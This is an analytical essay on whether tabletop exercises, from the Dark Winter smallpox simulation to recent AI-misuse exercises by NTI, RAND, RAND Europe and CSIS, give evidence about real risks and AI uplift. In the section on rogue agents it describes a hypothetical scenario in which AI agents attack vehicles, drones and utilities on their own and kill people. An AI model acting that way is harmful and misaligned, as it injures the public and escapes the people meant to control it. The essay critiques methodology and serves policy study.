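The vaccine figures support Lakoff on the main point. At the first meeting, the players chose to vaccinate mainly the contacts of patients, to save doses. In the script, political pressure then forced a change of policy on 11 December. Three states received a million doses each and 12 states received 500,000 each, a total of 9 million. Another 1.75 million went to the armed forces and the National Guard, which left 1.25 million for the second meeting. The players' most important decision lasted two days, and they had no say in its reversal. Rubel described this problem in military games, where organisers who skip ahead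 have to assume decisions that the players never made.

Dark Winter also began after the attack had succeeded, so in terms of the risk chain it addressed only the harm per success, not the chance of success. A memo in the script states that making a smallpox weapon would far exceed the abilities of any known terrorist organisation, and that a state was probably behind the attack. *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999), an earlier scenario by one of the exercise's designers, likewise limits the threat to terrorists with state backing.

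### Each case infects ten others

The projected toll depends mostly on one number. The designers assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R, and it works like compound interest:

new cases after n further generations = first cases × Rⁿ

The table applies the formula to 3,000 first cases. Its last column uses the rates from Atlantic Storm, a 2005 smallpox exercise in which each case infected three others at first and 0.25 after that.

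| Generation | Ten per case (Dark Winter) | Three per case | Three, then 0.25 (Atlantic Storm's rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Second | 30,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Third | 300,000 | 27,000 | 2,250 |
| Fourth | 3,000,000 | 81,000 | about 560 |
| *Total* | *3,333,000* | *120,000* | *about 14,800* |

Lowering the rate from ten to three makes the fourth generation 37 times smaller. No other assumption in the exercise matters nearly as much.

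The starting figure matches the script, where the projection begins with 3,000 cases on 17 December and multiplies by ten every 17 days until 6 February. According to Duffy, the 3,000 were infected in the initial attack on three shopping malls, for which the designers thought 30 grams of weaponised virus would be enough. The script's chart labels the 3 million cases on 6 February "total", but that is the number of new cases in the last generation, and the total would be about 3.3 million.

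These calculations leave out any response, which makes them unreliable even at lower rates. If 1,000 people caught smallpox and each case infected three others, there would be about 77 trillion cases after a year, roughly 10,000 for every person on Earth. Dark Winter's projection covers a shorter time, but it too leaves out a response, the new vaccine in its own script. The president tells the council that manufacturers will have the first doses in five weeks and can make 12 million a month. The first doses would be ready in late January, in time to prevent some of the fourth generation of cases.

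J. Michael Lane, who had directed the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), objected to the assumed transmission rate. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, he said patients rarely infected more than two or three people, and usually only after prolonged contact. People with smallpox don't pass it on until they have symptoms, and by then most feel too ill to get out of bed. Lane also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

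The historical record mostly supports Lane. In 15 of 20 outbreaks from the 1960s and 1970s, the average patient infected fewer than two people. But these averages are too low for an unvaccinated country, because many people around the patients were immune and health workers were trying to stop the spread.

Gani and Leach tried to allow for immunity in a 2001 model. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* reports that they estimated four to six new infections per case, and that the number could reach 10 to 12 in hospitals and among poor, crowded populations. They thought estimates of 10 to 20 came from atypical outbreaks and estimates of around two overlooked existing immunity. At five infections per case, Dark Winter's fourth generation would have had 375,000 cases. Ten infections per case is possible for a time in bad conditions, but the designers applied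 that rate three times in a row to a whole country that knew it was under attack.

### Where the ten came from

Duffy and Lakoff give different accounts of how the designers chose the rate. In Duffy's account, they started with 34 occasions when a traveller brought smallpox into a country free of it. They narrowed these to the 24 that happened in winter, when smallpox spreads best, and then to the six that most resembled their scenario. Those six had 10 to 19 second-generation cases each, so a rate of 10 seemed conservative. In Lakoff's account, they chose a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia as their model because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely.

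The designers may have had both reasons, but even the first relies on their judgement of how closely an old outbreak resembles the scenario. Designers who want a severe epidemic will tend to see a resemblance in severe outbreaks. They could have avoided this bias by setting the criteria for resemblance before looking at the case numbers, or by also showing the players what would happen at the average rate.

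The Yugoslav outbreak is evidence against assuming that each case infects ten others for several generations. A pilgrim brought the virus home and infected 11 people, and nobody recognised the disease. Those 11 infected 140 more, or about 13 each. Then the authorities identified smallpox, imposed quarantines and vaccinated almost everyone, and the 140 infected only 23, or about 0.2 each. The high rates occurred in the weeks before anyone suspected smallpox, whereas in Dark Winter doctors identified it within days of the first symptoms.

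*Dark Winter*'s designers could fairly reply that Yugoslavia, unlike the US, had enough vaccine for its whole population. But Yugoslavia in 1972 was still a poor match because of the social conditions there. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) points out that most of the patients were Kosovan Albanians, a marginalised group with few public health services, which made the epidemic harder to control. The exercise used the epidemic's numbers without including these conditions.

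Randy Larsen, another of the designers, defends the exercise differently in an interview, Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter*. He calls the transmission rate irrelevant because the purpose was to find out whether the US was prepared. He misremembers the rate as three, when the script's projection multiplies by ten at every step. We can test his argument against the exercise's main finding on supply, that the vaccine would run out.

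In past outbreaks, health workers gave a median of 2,155 vaccine doses per case. At that ratio, 12 million doses are enough for about 5,600 cases. The attack alone caused 3,000, so the vaccine would have run out unless fewer than about 2,600 cases followed. Even the rates from Atlantic Storm would produce more than four times that many. Larsen is therefore right that the shortage doesn't depend on a rate of ten, although it does depend on an attack that infects thousands of people at once. The calculation is rough, because health workers often vaccinate more people than necessary. New York vaccinated more than 6 million in 1947 in response to one imported case.

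The vaccine shortage also proved easier to fix than the players had reason to think, since an exercise can include only the resources its designers know about. In 2002, researchers found that the old vaccine could be diluted at least fivefold and still work, and the drug company Aventis turned out to have tens of millions of doses in storage.

### Two sequels

Atlantic Storm, in January 2005, was a mock summit of world leaders. Madeleine Albright, a former secretary of state, played the US president, and Gro Harlem Brundtland played her old role as head of the World Health Organization. In the scenario, terrorists released smallpox in Istanbul, Frankfurt and Rotterdam, and then in American cities. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* calls the transmission rate of three new cases per existing case relatively conservative. At a rate of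 0.25, every four cases would lead to only one new one, so the outbreak would soon die out.

Even with this much milder epidemic, hospitals could not cope and vaccine stocks ran out, according to a feature that History News Network republished. The players were also surprised by how unevenly countries had stocked the vaccine. If the same problems appear whether each case infects ten people or three, they probably don't depend on the transmission rate. But the two exercises differed in many other ways. Their results are also not fully independent, because the Johns Hopkins center that helped to lead both had been warning about these problems for years. The military games that the same experts attended repeatedly had a similar weakness.

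The same center held Clade X on 15 May 2018. In this scenario, an extremist group releases an engineered virus that kills about 150 million people. According to the notes on the model behind these figures, people in a real outbreak change their behaviour, which slows the spread, so the toll is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says Clade X was meant to educate senior leaders, unlike exercises that test an organisation's procedures. An upper limit may be enough for that purpose if the leaders know it is one.

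### The exercises before COVID-19

Three large exercises held in the four years before COVID-19 can be compared with the pandemic itself. England's health authorities led Exercise Cygnus, which had more than 950 participants. The US health department ran Crimson Contagion with 12 states and dozens of hospitals. The Johns Hopkins center held Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation.

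| Exercise | Scenario | What held up | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus (October 2016) | Influenza kills 200,000 to 400,000 people in the UK | The UK could not cope with a severe pandemic; social care was a weak point | Planners took widespread infection for granted and prepared no lockdown |
| Crimson Contagion (January to August 2019) | Influenza kills 586,000 Americans | Confusion over which agency was in charge; shortages of masks and ventilators | Influenza already had antiviral drugs and an established way to make vaccines |
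| Event 201 (October 2019) | A new coronavirus kills 65 million people in 18 months | People with mild symptoms spread the virus; misinformation and economic damage | The toll; no vaccine in the first year |

The exercises' findings about coordination and supply were the most accurate. In spring 2020, American states bid against one another for protective equipment, the White House moved leadership of the response from one agency to another, and British care homes suffered badly. Readers of the reports on Cygnus and Crimson Contagion would have expected much of this.

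These successes are weaker evidence for the method than they seem. Almost every large exercise finds that agencies are unsure who is in charge and that supplies would run short, and both problems occur in almost every large emergency. Predicting them correctly therefore doesn't show that a particular exercise was realistic. More specific findings, such as Cygnus's finding that social care was weak, are stronger evidence.

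The exercises were less accurate about the disease. Event 201's scenario was much deadlier than the COVID-19 pandemic, although the exercise has a reputation for foresight because it featured a coronavirus only weeks before one appeared. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, less than a quarter of the scenario's toll, which covered a shorter period. The first large vaccination campaigns began within a year of the virus's discovery. The organisers had not presented the scenario as a forecast, and said so publicly in January 2020.

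Crimson Contagion came closer, with a projection of 586,000 American deaths. The official toll passed that number in May 2021 and later exceeded a million. The closer match was partly luck, since the exercise was about a different virus and the final toll depended on vaccines and policies that the exercise's designers could not have known about.

The choice of disease shaped the plans. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risk, notes that most exercises before COVID-19 concerned influenza, and suggests that this may have left officials with the wrong expectations. British planners assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so they prepared to treat the sick and manage the deaths. They gave much less thought to mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns. The UK's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had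 prepared for the wrong pandemic. English officials had held a small coronavirus exercise, Exercise Alice, in February 2016, but it had little influence on the national plan.

*Pacific Eclipse*, a smallpox exercise about an outbreak that starts in Fiji, took place on 9 and 10 December 2019, when the first COVID-19 patients were already falling ill. Participants voted by phone on what to do at each stage, and their decisions varied widely and sometimes conflicted. The organisers' report, *Pacific Eclipse* (2021), describes the scenarios as "validated to some extent" by COVID-19. That claim is fair for general recommendations such as faster diagnosis and bigger stockpiles, but less convincing for finding and isolating cases. Isolating cases works well for smallpox because infectious people are visibly ill, but many people spread COVID-19 before they had symptoms or without ever having them.

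### From a simulation to a vaccination campaign

Dark Winter had far more influence than Cygnus or Crimson Contagion. Lakoff explains this by treating scenarios as a tool of persuasion. In the late 1990s, advocates of biodefence could only describe what would happen if someone attacked, and they were competing for attention with people warning about nuclear proliferation, the Y2K computer bug and the rise of China. Many security officials doubted the threat because no such attack had ever happened and nobody could say how likely one was. An exercise let officials experience an attack, but it didn't show how likely one was.

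The designers said openly that they wanted to raise awareness and "catalyze actions". They chose players whom current officials would believe, and afterwards showed a video of the simulated epidemic to audiences that included Vice President Dick Cheney and leading members of Congress. One committee chairman said it felt like being in the middle of a movie. He asked his staff how the country had brought the epidemic under control, and they told him it had not. Several players also testified to Congress. Hamburg, who had played the health secretary, told a Senate committee how the council had learned of the first cases.

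It is hard to say how much of the later policy came from Dark Winter. The attacks of 11 September came less than three months after the exercise, and the first anthrax letters followed within weeks (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism*, 2002). Federal spending on biodefence then rose quickly. The Simons Center's *Bioterrorism and Pandemic Response* (2017) describes this spending as a response to the gaps that both Dark Winter and the anthrax letters had revealed. Congress might have spent as much without the exercise, though perhaps less of it on smallpox.

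A committee of vaccine experts expected to recommend smallpox vaccination for about 15,000 health workers. The number in press reports soon rose to 500,000, according to Relias Media's *Is fear of airborne smallpox behind the federal government's desire for more*. The committee had received no assessment of the risk of an attack, and members said they had never recommended a vaccine without knowing the risk of the disease. The government eventually planned to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases. Defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to Dark Winter several times, Scientific American reported.

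Lane wanted to vaccinate only about 40,000 emergency workers in advance, which was much closer than the full plan to the number who actually received the vaccine. According to an estimate in Dark Winter's script, as many as one vaccination in 5,000 might cause a serious and possibly fatal complication. At that rate, the full plan could have seriously harmed about 2,100 people to protect against an attack that might never come.

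This influence is not evidence that the scenario was accurate. The officials who watched the video could not tell from it whether the true rate was two or ten, so they would have been equally alarmed either way. By contrast, Cygnus's main finding was correct, but the government had finished acting on only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

Supporters of Dark Winter can still argue that it led to good policy. The epidemiologist Donald Henderson, who led the global eradication of smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins center, thought an attack unlikely but potentially catastrophic. A vaccine stockpile may be a sensible precaution even if each case infects only three people. But governments also need roughly accurate estimates to choose between threats. If an exercise makes smallpox look 37 times worse than it is, they may spend money on it that would have saved more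 lives if spent on influenza.

The arms-control expert Milton Leitenberg made a similar complaint to Fox News (2009). He said that Dark Winter had tripled the normal transmission rate, which made a disastrous outcome certain, and that pandemic flu was the more substantial threat. He also warned that exaggeration encourages some people to attempt such attacks. One piece of evidence for this is a 1999 memo in which the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A widely publicised exercise could therefore increase the number of attempts, which is the factor in the risk chain that exercises measure worst.

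### Do exercises improve later performance?

An exercise with the wrong numbers might still be worth holding if it left people better prepared. Dark Winter's players thought so. John Hamre, who had proposed the exercise, told Congress that the country would need many more, and Lakoff reports that the CDC later paid RAND to design and run a nationwide programme of them.

There is little good research on whether such programmes work. Most studies survey participants soon afterwards about what they learned or how confident they feel, and the answers are usually positive. Few studies follow the same people into a real emergency. When researchers compare organisations after a disaster, they have trouble separating the effect of exercises from that of good management, because a well-run hospital probably holds more exercises and would have coped better even if it had held none. Wong and Heath found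 a similar lack of evidence for military games.

Dark Winter and Crimson Contagion show that an exercise makes little difference unless someone has the money, authority and time to act on it. According to the Simons Center, assessments of the US response to Ebola in 2014 to 2016 concluded that the country had still not learned the lessons of Dark Winter. Crimson Contagion identified the shortage of protective equipment, but its draft report appeared in October 2019, which left almost no time to buy any. Both exercises may still have taught people something.

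Researchers could test the effect with ordinary outbreaks, which are common enough to study. They would randomly assign half of a group of health districts to hold an exercise, then compare how quickly the two halves traced the contacts of their next measles case. If 50% of districts would finish within two days without an exercise and 65% would with one, the trial would need about 170 districts in each group, by the formula used earlier for repeated games. The US has around 3,000 local health departments, which is enough for such a trial. The result would apply more directly to familiar diseases than to new ones.

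## What have tabletop exercises about AI-enabled attacks shown?

Like Dark Winter, most exercises about AI-enabled attacks begin after the disaster has happened. Senior people discuss what to do, and the organisers publish recommendations. These exercises have found gaps in governments' plans, but they have produced almost no evidence about misuse uplift because the organisers usually decide beforehand that AI helped the attacker.

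### The Munich exercise

In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held an exercise at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 14 participants were senior figures in AI, biotechnology, security and public health. They included the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, a former president of NTI, and two people from Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA.

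The story had three stages, or "moves". In the first, set in July 2026, about 55,000 people in 13 countries had caught a virus that showed signs of genetic engineering. Four weeks later, investigators traced it to KILL-9, an extremist group in the fictional country of Ankovia, and confirmed that the group had used AI tools to design it. By the third move, a year later, 857 million people had caught the virus and 60 million had died. The participants then played members of an international commission and discussed how to prevent such misuse.

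The organisers gave KILL-9 plenty of money, trained virologists and apocalyptic goals. They also chose its AI tools, had it pose as a biotechnology start-up to buy what it needed, and made its attack succeed. An earlier exercise by FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, similarly began with an AI-engineered pathogen already spreading around the world.

Severance and colleagues list six findings:

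- The scenario is plausible and worrying enough to justify action soon.
- AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons and raising the harm they could do.
- Existing security arrangements cannot deal with the threat, but defenders could intervene at many points.
- Developers of AI tools for biology can take the lead on safeguards.
- Governments need an official international forum on these risks.
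- Safeguards should not unduly restrict beneficial research.

### Plausible compared with what?

The participants' verdict is some evidence about whether the scenario is plausible, because they could have called it far-fetched. The head of a military microbiology institute would probably have objected to an obvious absurdity. But the script did not allow KILL-9 to fail in the laboratory, get useless designs from its AI tools or arouse a supplier's suspicion, so it would have run the same way whether such tools help attackers enormously or not at all.

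Severance and colleagues write that, according to participants, the exercise "demonstrated" that AI tools offer technically feasible ways to engineer pandemic pathogens. But the participants only watched fictional news reports and talked, without designing or making anything. Their discussion can show what experts believe about feasibility, but it can't demonstrate that the methods are feasible.

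Calling the scenario "plausible" is also a weak claim about its probability. Several participants classed it with events that security professionals take seriously despite their assumed low probability, which could mean one in ten or one in a million. Suppose an attack needs six steps to work, and each has a 70% chance if the earlier ones have worked. Every step sounds plausible, but the chance that all six work is only about 12%. People can miss this in a detailed story because they tend to judge a story by how well its parts fit together.

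In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, the defence specialists Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue more broadly that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses a chemical weapon in Ukraine, and that after 2001 "untested hypothetical scenarios" drowned out people who knew the weapons. NTI did invite such people to its exercise, so the criticism is stronger as a point about priorities, since officials cannot spend the same time on KILL-9 and on weapons already in use. But the use of chemical weapons today doesn't make an AI-enabled biological attack less plausible.

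NTI could have designed the exercise to allow for a finding of no uplift. Before the discussion, the organisers could have privately asked each of the 14 participants to estimate KILL-9's chance of success with and without its AI tools. These estimates would have been imprecise, but some or all participants might have given the same number for both, which would have indicated that they expected no uplift.

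The missing comparison matters especially because KILL-9 has its own virologists, who might have made a dangerous virus without AI. Participants pointed out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had failed to develop biological weapons mainly because they lacked expertise or because the authorities intervened in time. They thought that AI, particularly language models, might let less expert groups succeed in future. They must have held that belief before the exercise, because KILL-9 already has the expertise and uses specialised design tools rather than a chatbot.

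### Skill, supplies and the limits of discussion

The participants agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could currently make such a virus with AI's help. Several expected this to change. They imagined a user giving a language model the goal and the model then directing design tools and robotic laboratories with little human involvement.

Others replied that AI can't supply restricted materials or equipment. They also stressed tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and can't easily write down. If they are right, AI could make a virus much easier to design and still leave a successful attack very unlikely. One participant added that states usually have the experts they need and so have less reason to use AI. Another thought AI would help terrorists more with attack and states more with defence.

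Severance and colleagues report this dispute fairly in the text, but in the summary they say only that AI is "eroding barriers". A show of hands would have provided a count, but they describe each side only as "some", "several" or "multiple" participants, so we can't tell whether three people or ten doubted that AI could replace practical skill.

It would not have settled who was right. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) has since challenged the importance of tacit knowledge, partly by citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. That example is a single success, and it involved chemistry rather than virology. The two sides disagree about what people can do in a laboratory with written guidance, and researchers can find out only by having people try harmless versions of the work.

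### What the appendix checks

NTI published the model behind its death toll, which few organisers do. In the model, built by two specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, each infected person infects 2.4 others at first, a figure from real outbreaks of a related virus. After 30 days, measures such as masks and distancing cut this by 40%, to 1.44. The model is more careful than Dark Winter's projection.

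Even so, the toll depends heavily on a few choices. If the measures had cut transmission by two-thirds, each case would have infected only 0.8 others and the outbreak would have shrunk. The appendix gives results for only one set of values. Four of the ten values in its main table have "Scenario" as their source, meaning the designers chose them. One of these is the share of infected people who become severely ill, which largely determines how many die.

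At least one value is badly wrong. The model uses a rate of 4 million vaccinations a day, which Severance and colleagues call close to the peak during COVID-19, but the world gave about 9 billion doses in 2021, or roughly 25 million a day on average. The error hardly affects the death toll, because the vaccine arrives just as the scenario ends. But it suggests that the numbers were checked less carefully than a case count as precise as 856,763,136 implies.

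The AI part of the scenario has no such appendix. Severance and colleagues describe what the tools do but don't estimate how much time they saved KILL-9, how often their designs would work, or what the group could have made without them. The appendix covers the harm per success in the risk chain, but not the chance of success.

### Force multiplier or game changer?

RAND has run a much larger series of exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, one of the researchers, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in the year before the first report came out in October 2025. A session takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people, usually playing the US president's senior security advisers, discuss a crisis over two turns, and the crisis typically gets worse in the second.

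The scenario closest to misuse uplift is "Viral Uplift". *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of it with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus that someone generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

Players' policy recommendations consistently depended on a few judgements. One was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. In ordinary military usage, a force multiplier makes existing forces more effective, while a game changer makes something newly possible. A player who sees AI as a force multiplier might recommend watching the few groups that already have biologists, while one who sees it as a game changer might recommend restricting AI models, because there would be too many potential attackers to watch. Players also disagreed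 about whether to restrict models or pursue particular groups.

Whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer depends largely on the size and kind of uplift, so players had to estimate the uplift themselves before they could recommend anything. They learned from the script that AI had generated a virus, but not what the same people could have done without AI. Nothing that happened in the two-hour exercise could show which view was right, and running the scenario many more times would not show it either.

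Shenk and colleagues' result is still useful because it suggests that learning whether AI provides uplift would change what officials do. If players had recommended the same policies whatever they thought of AI, there would be less reason to pay for expensive studies of uplift. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which may be worth having either way because it also helps against natural outbreaks.

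RAND could test directly how beliefs about uplift affect policy. It could tell a randomly chosen half of the groups that AI triples an attacker's chance of success and the other half that AI makes no difference, then compare the policies they choose. The test would need far more than ten runs.

An earlier RAND exercise had a similar result. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a report also titled *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of a scenario in which China and an American company race towards AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Again, they could not learn from the game whether they were right.

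### Rogue agents and racing companies

The RAND series includes two scenarios about cyberattacks, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of Robot Insurgency in another *Infinite Potential* report. In the scenario, a huge attack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. Players learn in the second turn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own, so the scenario involves no human misuse.

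The first turn is still relevant to misuse because players had to respond before they knew who was responsible. Those who suspected China wanted to prepare for war, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted to work with China quickly to contain it. The government could not do both, so players wanted faster ways to trace an attack and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind it, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

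Intelligence Rising gives its players far more freedom. Teams play governments and technology companies that are competing to develop advanced AI, and they can negotiate, spy on one another or attack. It works as a wargame, although its designers call it a tabletop exercise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from 2020 to 2024. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events.

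The three people who ran the games also helped design them and wrote the paper. They are unusually open about the limits of this evidence, and acknowledge steering the story both openly and unintentionally. They swapped lessons between games, so their impressions are not independent. They completed the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and nearly half of the games took place in Britain.

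The set-up also explains some of the findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the game deals specifically with conditions resembling a race to advanced AI, and they report companies' tendency to race as a recurring pattern. Players could have refused to race, and some agreed to slow down, but giving rival teams their own victory conditions makes racing the obvious choice.

The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so that players would take rapid progress seriously. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to the designers' forecasts. A scripted assumption can therefore be correct, but the evidence for this one came from what AI companies built, not from the 43 games.

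### Exercises since April 2026

Governments have become more involved in these exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. At each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and could be downloaded by anyone, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

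In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran an exercise for members of two US House committees. The members defended American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five targets were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI or data, such as logistics software. The attacker won a target by placing three more tokens on it than the defender did.

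According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent adapted to the politicians' choices and moved towards whatever they had left exposed. The rules alone could produce much of this behaviour. Suppose each side has 30 tokens to spread across ten targets. If the defenders put three on every target, the attacker can put six on each of five targets and win all five. If the defenders put ten on each of three ports, the attacker can win the other seven targets with three tokens each. An attacker who can see or guess the defence will always find a gap. The agent's choice among the gaps is more informative, especially its late move from ports to the data that planners use to schedule cargo.

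CSIS also concludes that the exercise showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The agent's developers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past Chinese operations, so some resemblance was inevitable. A fairer test would hold back some real operations from the training data and check whether the agent could predict them.

The politicians also came with views about uplift. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that Representative Michael McCaul said at the event that his committee had already had extensive briefings on AI, including on how much destruction Anthropic's Mythos model could cause in the wrong hands.

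| Exercise | Who played the attacker | What organisers fixed in advance | Run without AI | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI at Munich (February 2025) | Nobody | The group, its skills and AI tools, its success, the death toll | None reported | Discussion; views on possible safeguards |
| Robot Insurgency (spring 2025) | Nobody | The cyberattack, its damage, the AI agents behind it | None reported | Key issues; abilities and plans that players wanted |
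| Viral Uplift (report April 2026) | Nobody | The AI-generated virus, its escape, the race for similar weapons | None reported | Key issues; abilities and plans that players wanted |
| European sessions (report July 2026) | Nobody | Criminals' use of one AI model, the release of another | None reported | Key issues; priorities for preparation |
| Red Kraken (July 2026) | An AI agent | The crisis, ten targets, the rule for winning | None reported | Each side's choices over three moves |
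| Intelligence Rising (2020 to 2024) | Any team that chose to attack | Roles, resources, possible paths of AI progress | None reported | Notes on 17 of 43 games; organisers' recollections |

In November 2026, NATO's cyber defence centre brought real AI agents into Crossed Swords, an exercise in Estonia that trains people for offensive cyber operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). An exercise like this could produce evidence of uplift if organisers gave the agents to only some of the teams, chosen at random, and set every team the same targets. But the other teams would then have worse tools, which is hard to justify when the purpose is to train everyone.

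### Preparedness as a defence

Most organisers would say they were not trying to measure uplift. Girven describes the aim of the RAND series as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues explain that advanced AI could have very large effects that nobody can foresee in detail, so governments will probably make much of their policy during crises. Governments can still prepare by working out which questions officials would ask, which abilities they would need and which plans they would want ready. A short exercise that organisers can repeat with many different groups is a cheap way to collect ideas about these needs.

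Scripting a successful attack makes sense for this purpose. A fire drill also assumes a fire, but that isn't evidence that the building is likely to burn down. If KILL-9 had failed in its laboratory, the participants would have had no pandemic to discuss, and a run without AI would have taught them little about governing AI.

The exercises have usefully revealed weaknesses in real governments, which those governments can check and correct. European officials had no agreed threshold for treating AI-enabled cyberattacks as a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding. They also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their countries' infrastructure was.

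Other results concern authority. Players in Robot Insurgency doubted that the US government could shut down selected robots and vehicles belonging to private companies, and disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves. In the European sessions, officials had a conflict of interest because acting against FlowGPT meant acting against a company their own government had funded.

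The Munich participants focused on where defenders could intervene, especially the point where an attacker moves from a computer design to physical work and has to obtain DNA, equipment and laboratory access. The script encouraged this focus by having KILL-9 pose as a start-up to buy its supplies. But the participants' advice doesn't depend on the size of the uplift, because an attacker needs physical materials with or without AI.

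Participants also compared several ways to prevent misuse of biological AI tools. They most favoured controlling who can use the most powerful tools. Most participants wanted to reject limits on training data or explore them only in narrow cases, because so much of the data is already public. One participant said that software that screens the tools' output for dangerous designs currently isn't "very good". These judgements are more informative than the verdict that the scenario was plausible, because participants had real alternatives and could have rejected any of them.

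The exercises have limits even as preparation, because players may ask for a plan that already exists. Of the 50 people in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations and only 17 were current or former officials, so some may not have known what the government already had. RAND's notetakers also record abilities that players only imply would be useful, which adds the notetakers' own judgement. Each supposed gap therefore needs checking with the agency responsible.

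Preparation also costs money, and an exercise gives officials little help in deciding how much to spend. Each new scenario adds useful measures to the list, but to choose between backup power systems and disease surveillance, a government needs some idea of how likely each disaster is and how much each measure would reduce the harm. Smith and colleagues plan to address part of this problem by rerunning scenarios with an ability players had asked for, such as rapid tracing of cyberattacks. If only some groups had the ability, RAND could compare how well the groups responded with and without it.

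The RAND reports mostly keep to the aim of preparedness. Smith and colleagues present AGI as hypothetical and their lists as ideas for further work. Shenk and colleagues report views about uplift as the players' judgements. Smith and colleagues go further by saying that trends across enough runs will let them judge which policies are best. If 40 groups recommend the same policy, that shows the policy is popular with people like the players, but it doesn't show that the policy would work.

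CSIS strays further from that aim when it draws conclusions about Beijing's behavior from one game against a program. NTI also strays further in its first two findings, which are about how serious the threat is rather than how to prepare for it. Severance and colleagues also call the scenario "representative" of a much wider range of AI-enabled biological threats, although they chose it themselves and compared it with no others. They could have made those findings conditional by saying that if AI tools let a group make such a virus, governments lack specific safeguards. The recommendations could have stayed the same, and readers would have known to look elsewhere for evidence that AI gives attackers this ability.

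## Do simulated attack-planning studies measure uplift?

Attack-planning studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, which exercises about AI-enabled attacks usually do not do. Participants play would-be attackers and write plans using either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone, usually assigned at random. Experts then score the plans, ideally without knowing who had AI, and the difference between the two groups' average scores is the estimate of uplift.

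However, nobody carries out the plans, and the people who write them don't want to hurt anyone. The studies also score the plans on a scale rather than estimating their chance of success.

### Two demonstrations without a comparison

Governments were testing what attackers could do with public information long before chatbots existed. From 1964 to 1967, an American nuclear weapons laboratory tested whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear bomb without access to secrets. The three physicists it hired had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear physics, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). They had public sources and computer support, Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*. After three person-years they had a "credible" design. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"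 Foreshadows Today's* (2003) recounts that they later learned the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The experiment showed that these physicists could produce such a design, at least on paper. Like a single wargame, it could not show how often others would succeed. It also could not show how much any single aid contributed, because the physicists had their training, the public literature and the computer at the same time.

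In the June 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver 97, a National Security Agency red team went beyond planning attacks on paper and broke into Defense Department networks with publicly available hacking tools. Most of the defenders had not been warned. The team only simulated its attacks on civilian systems such as power grids. The break-ins showed that government specialists could breach military networks with public tools. But the exercise had no comparison group of equally skilled people without the tools, or of amateurs with them, so it could not separate the value of the tools from the skill of the people using them.

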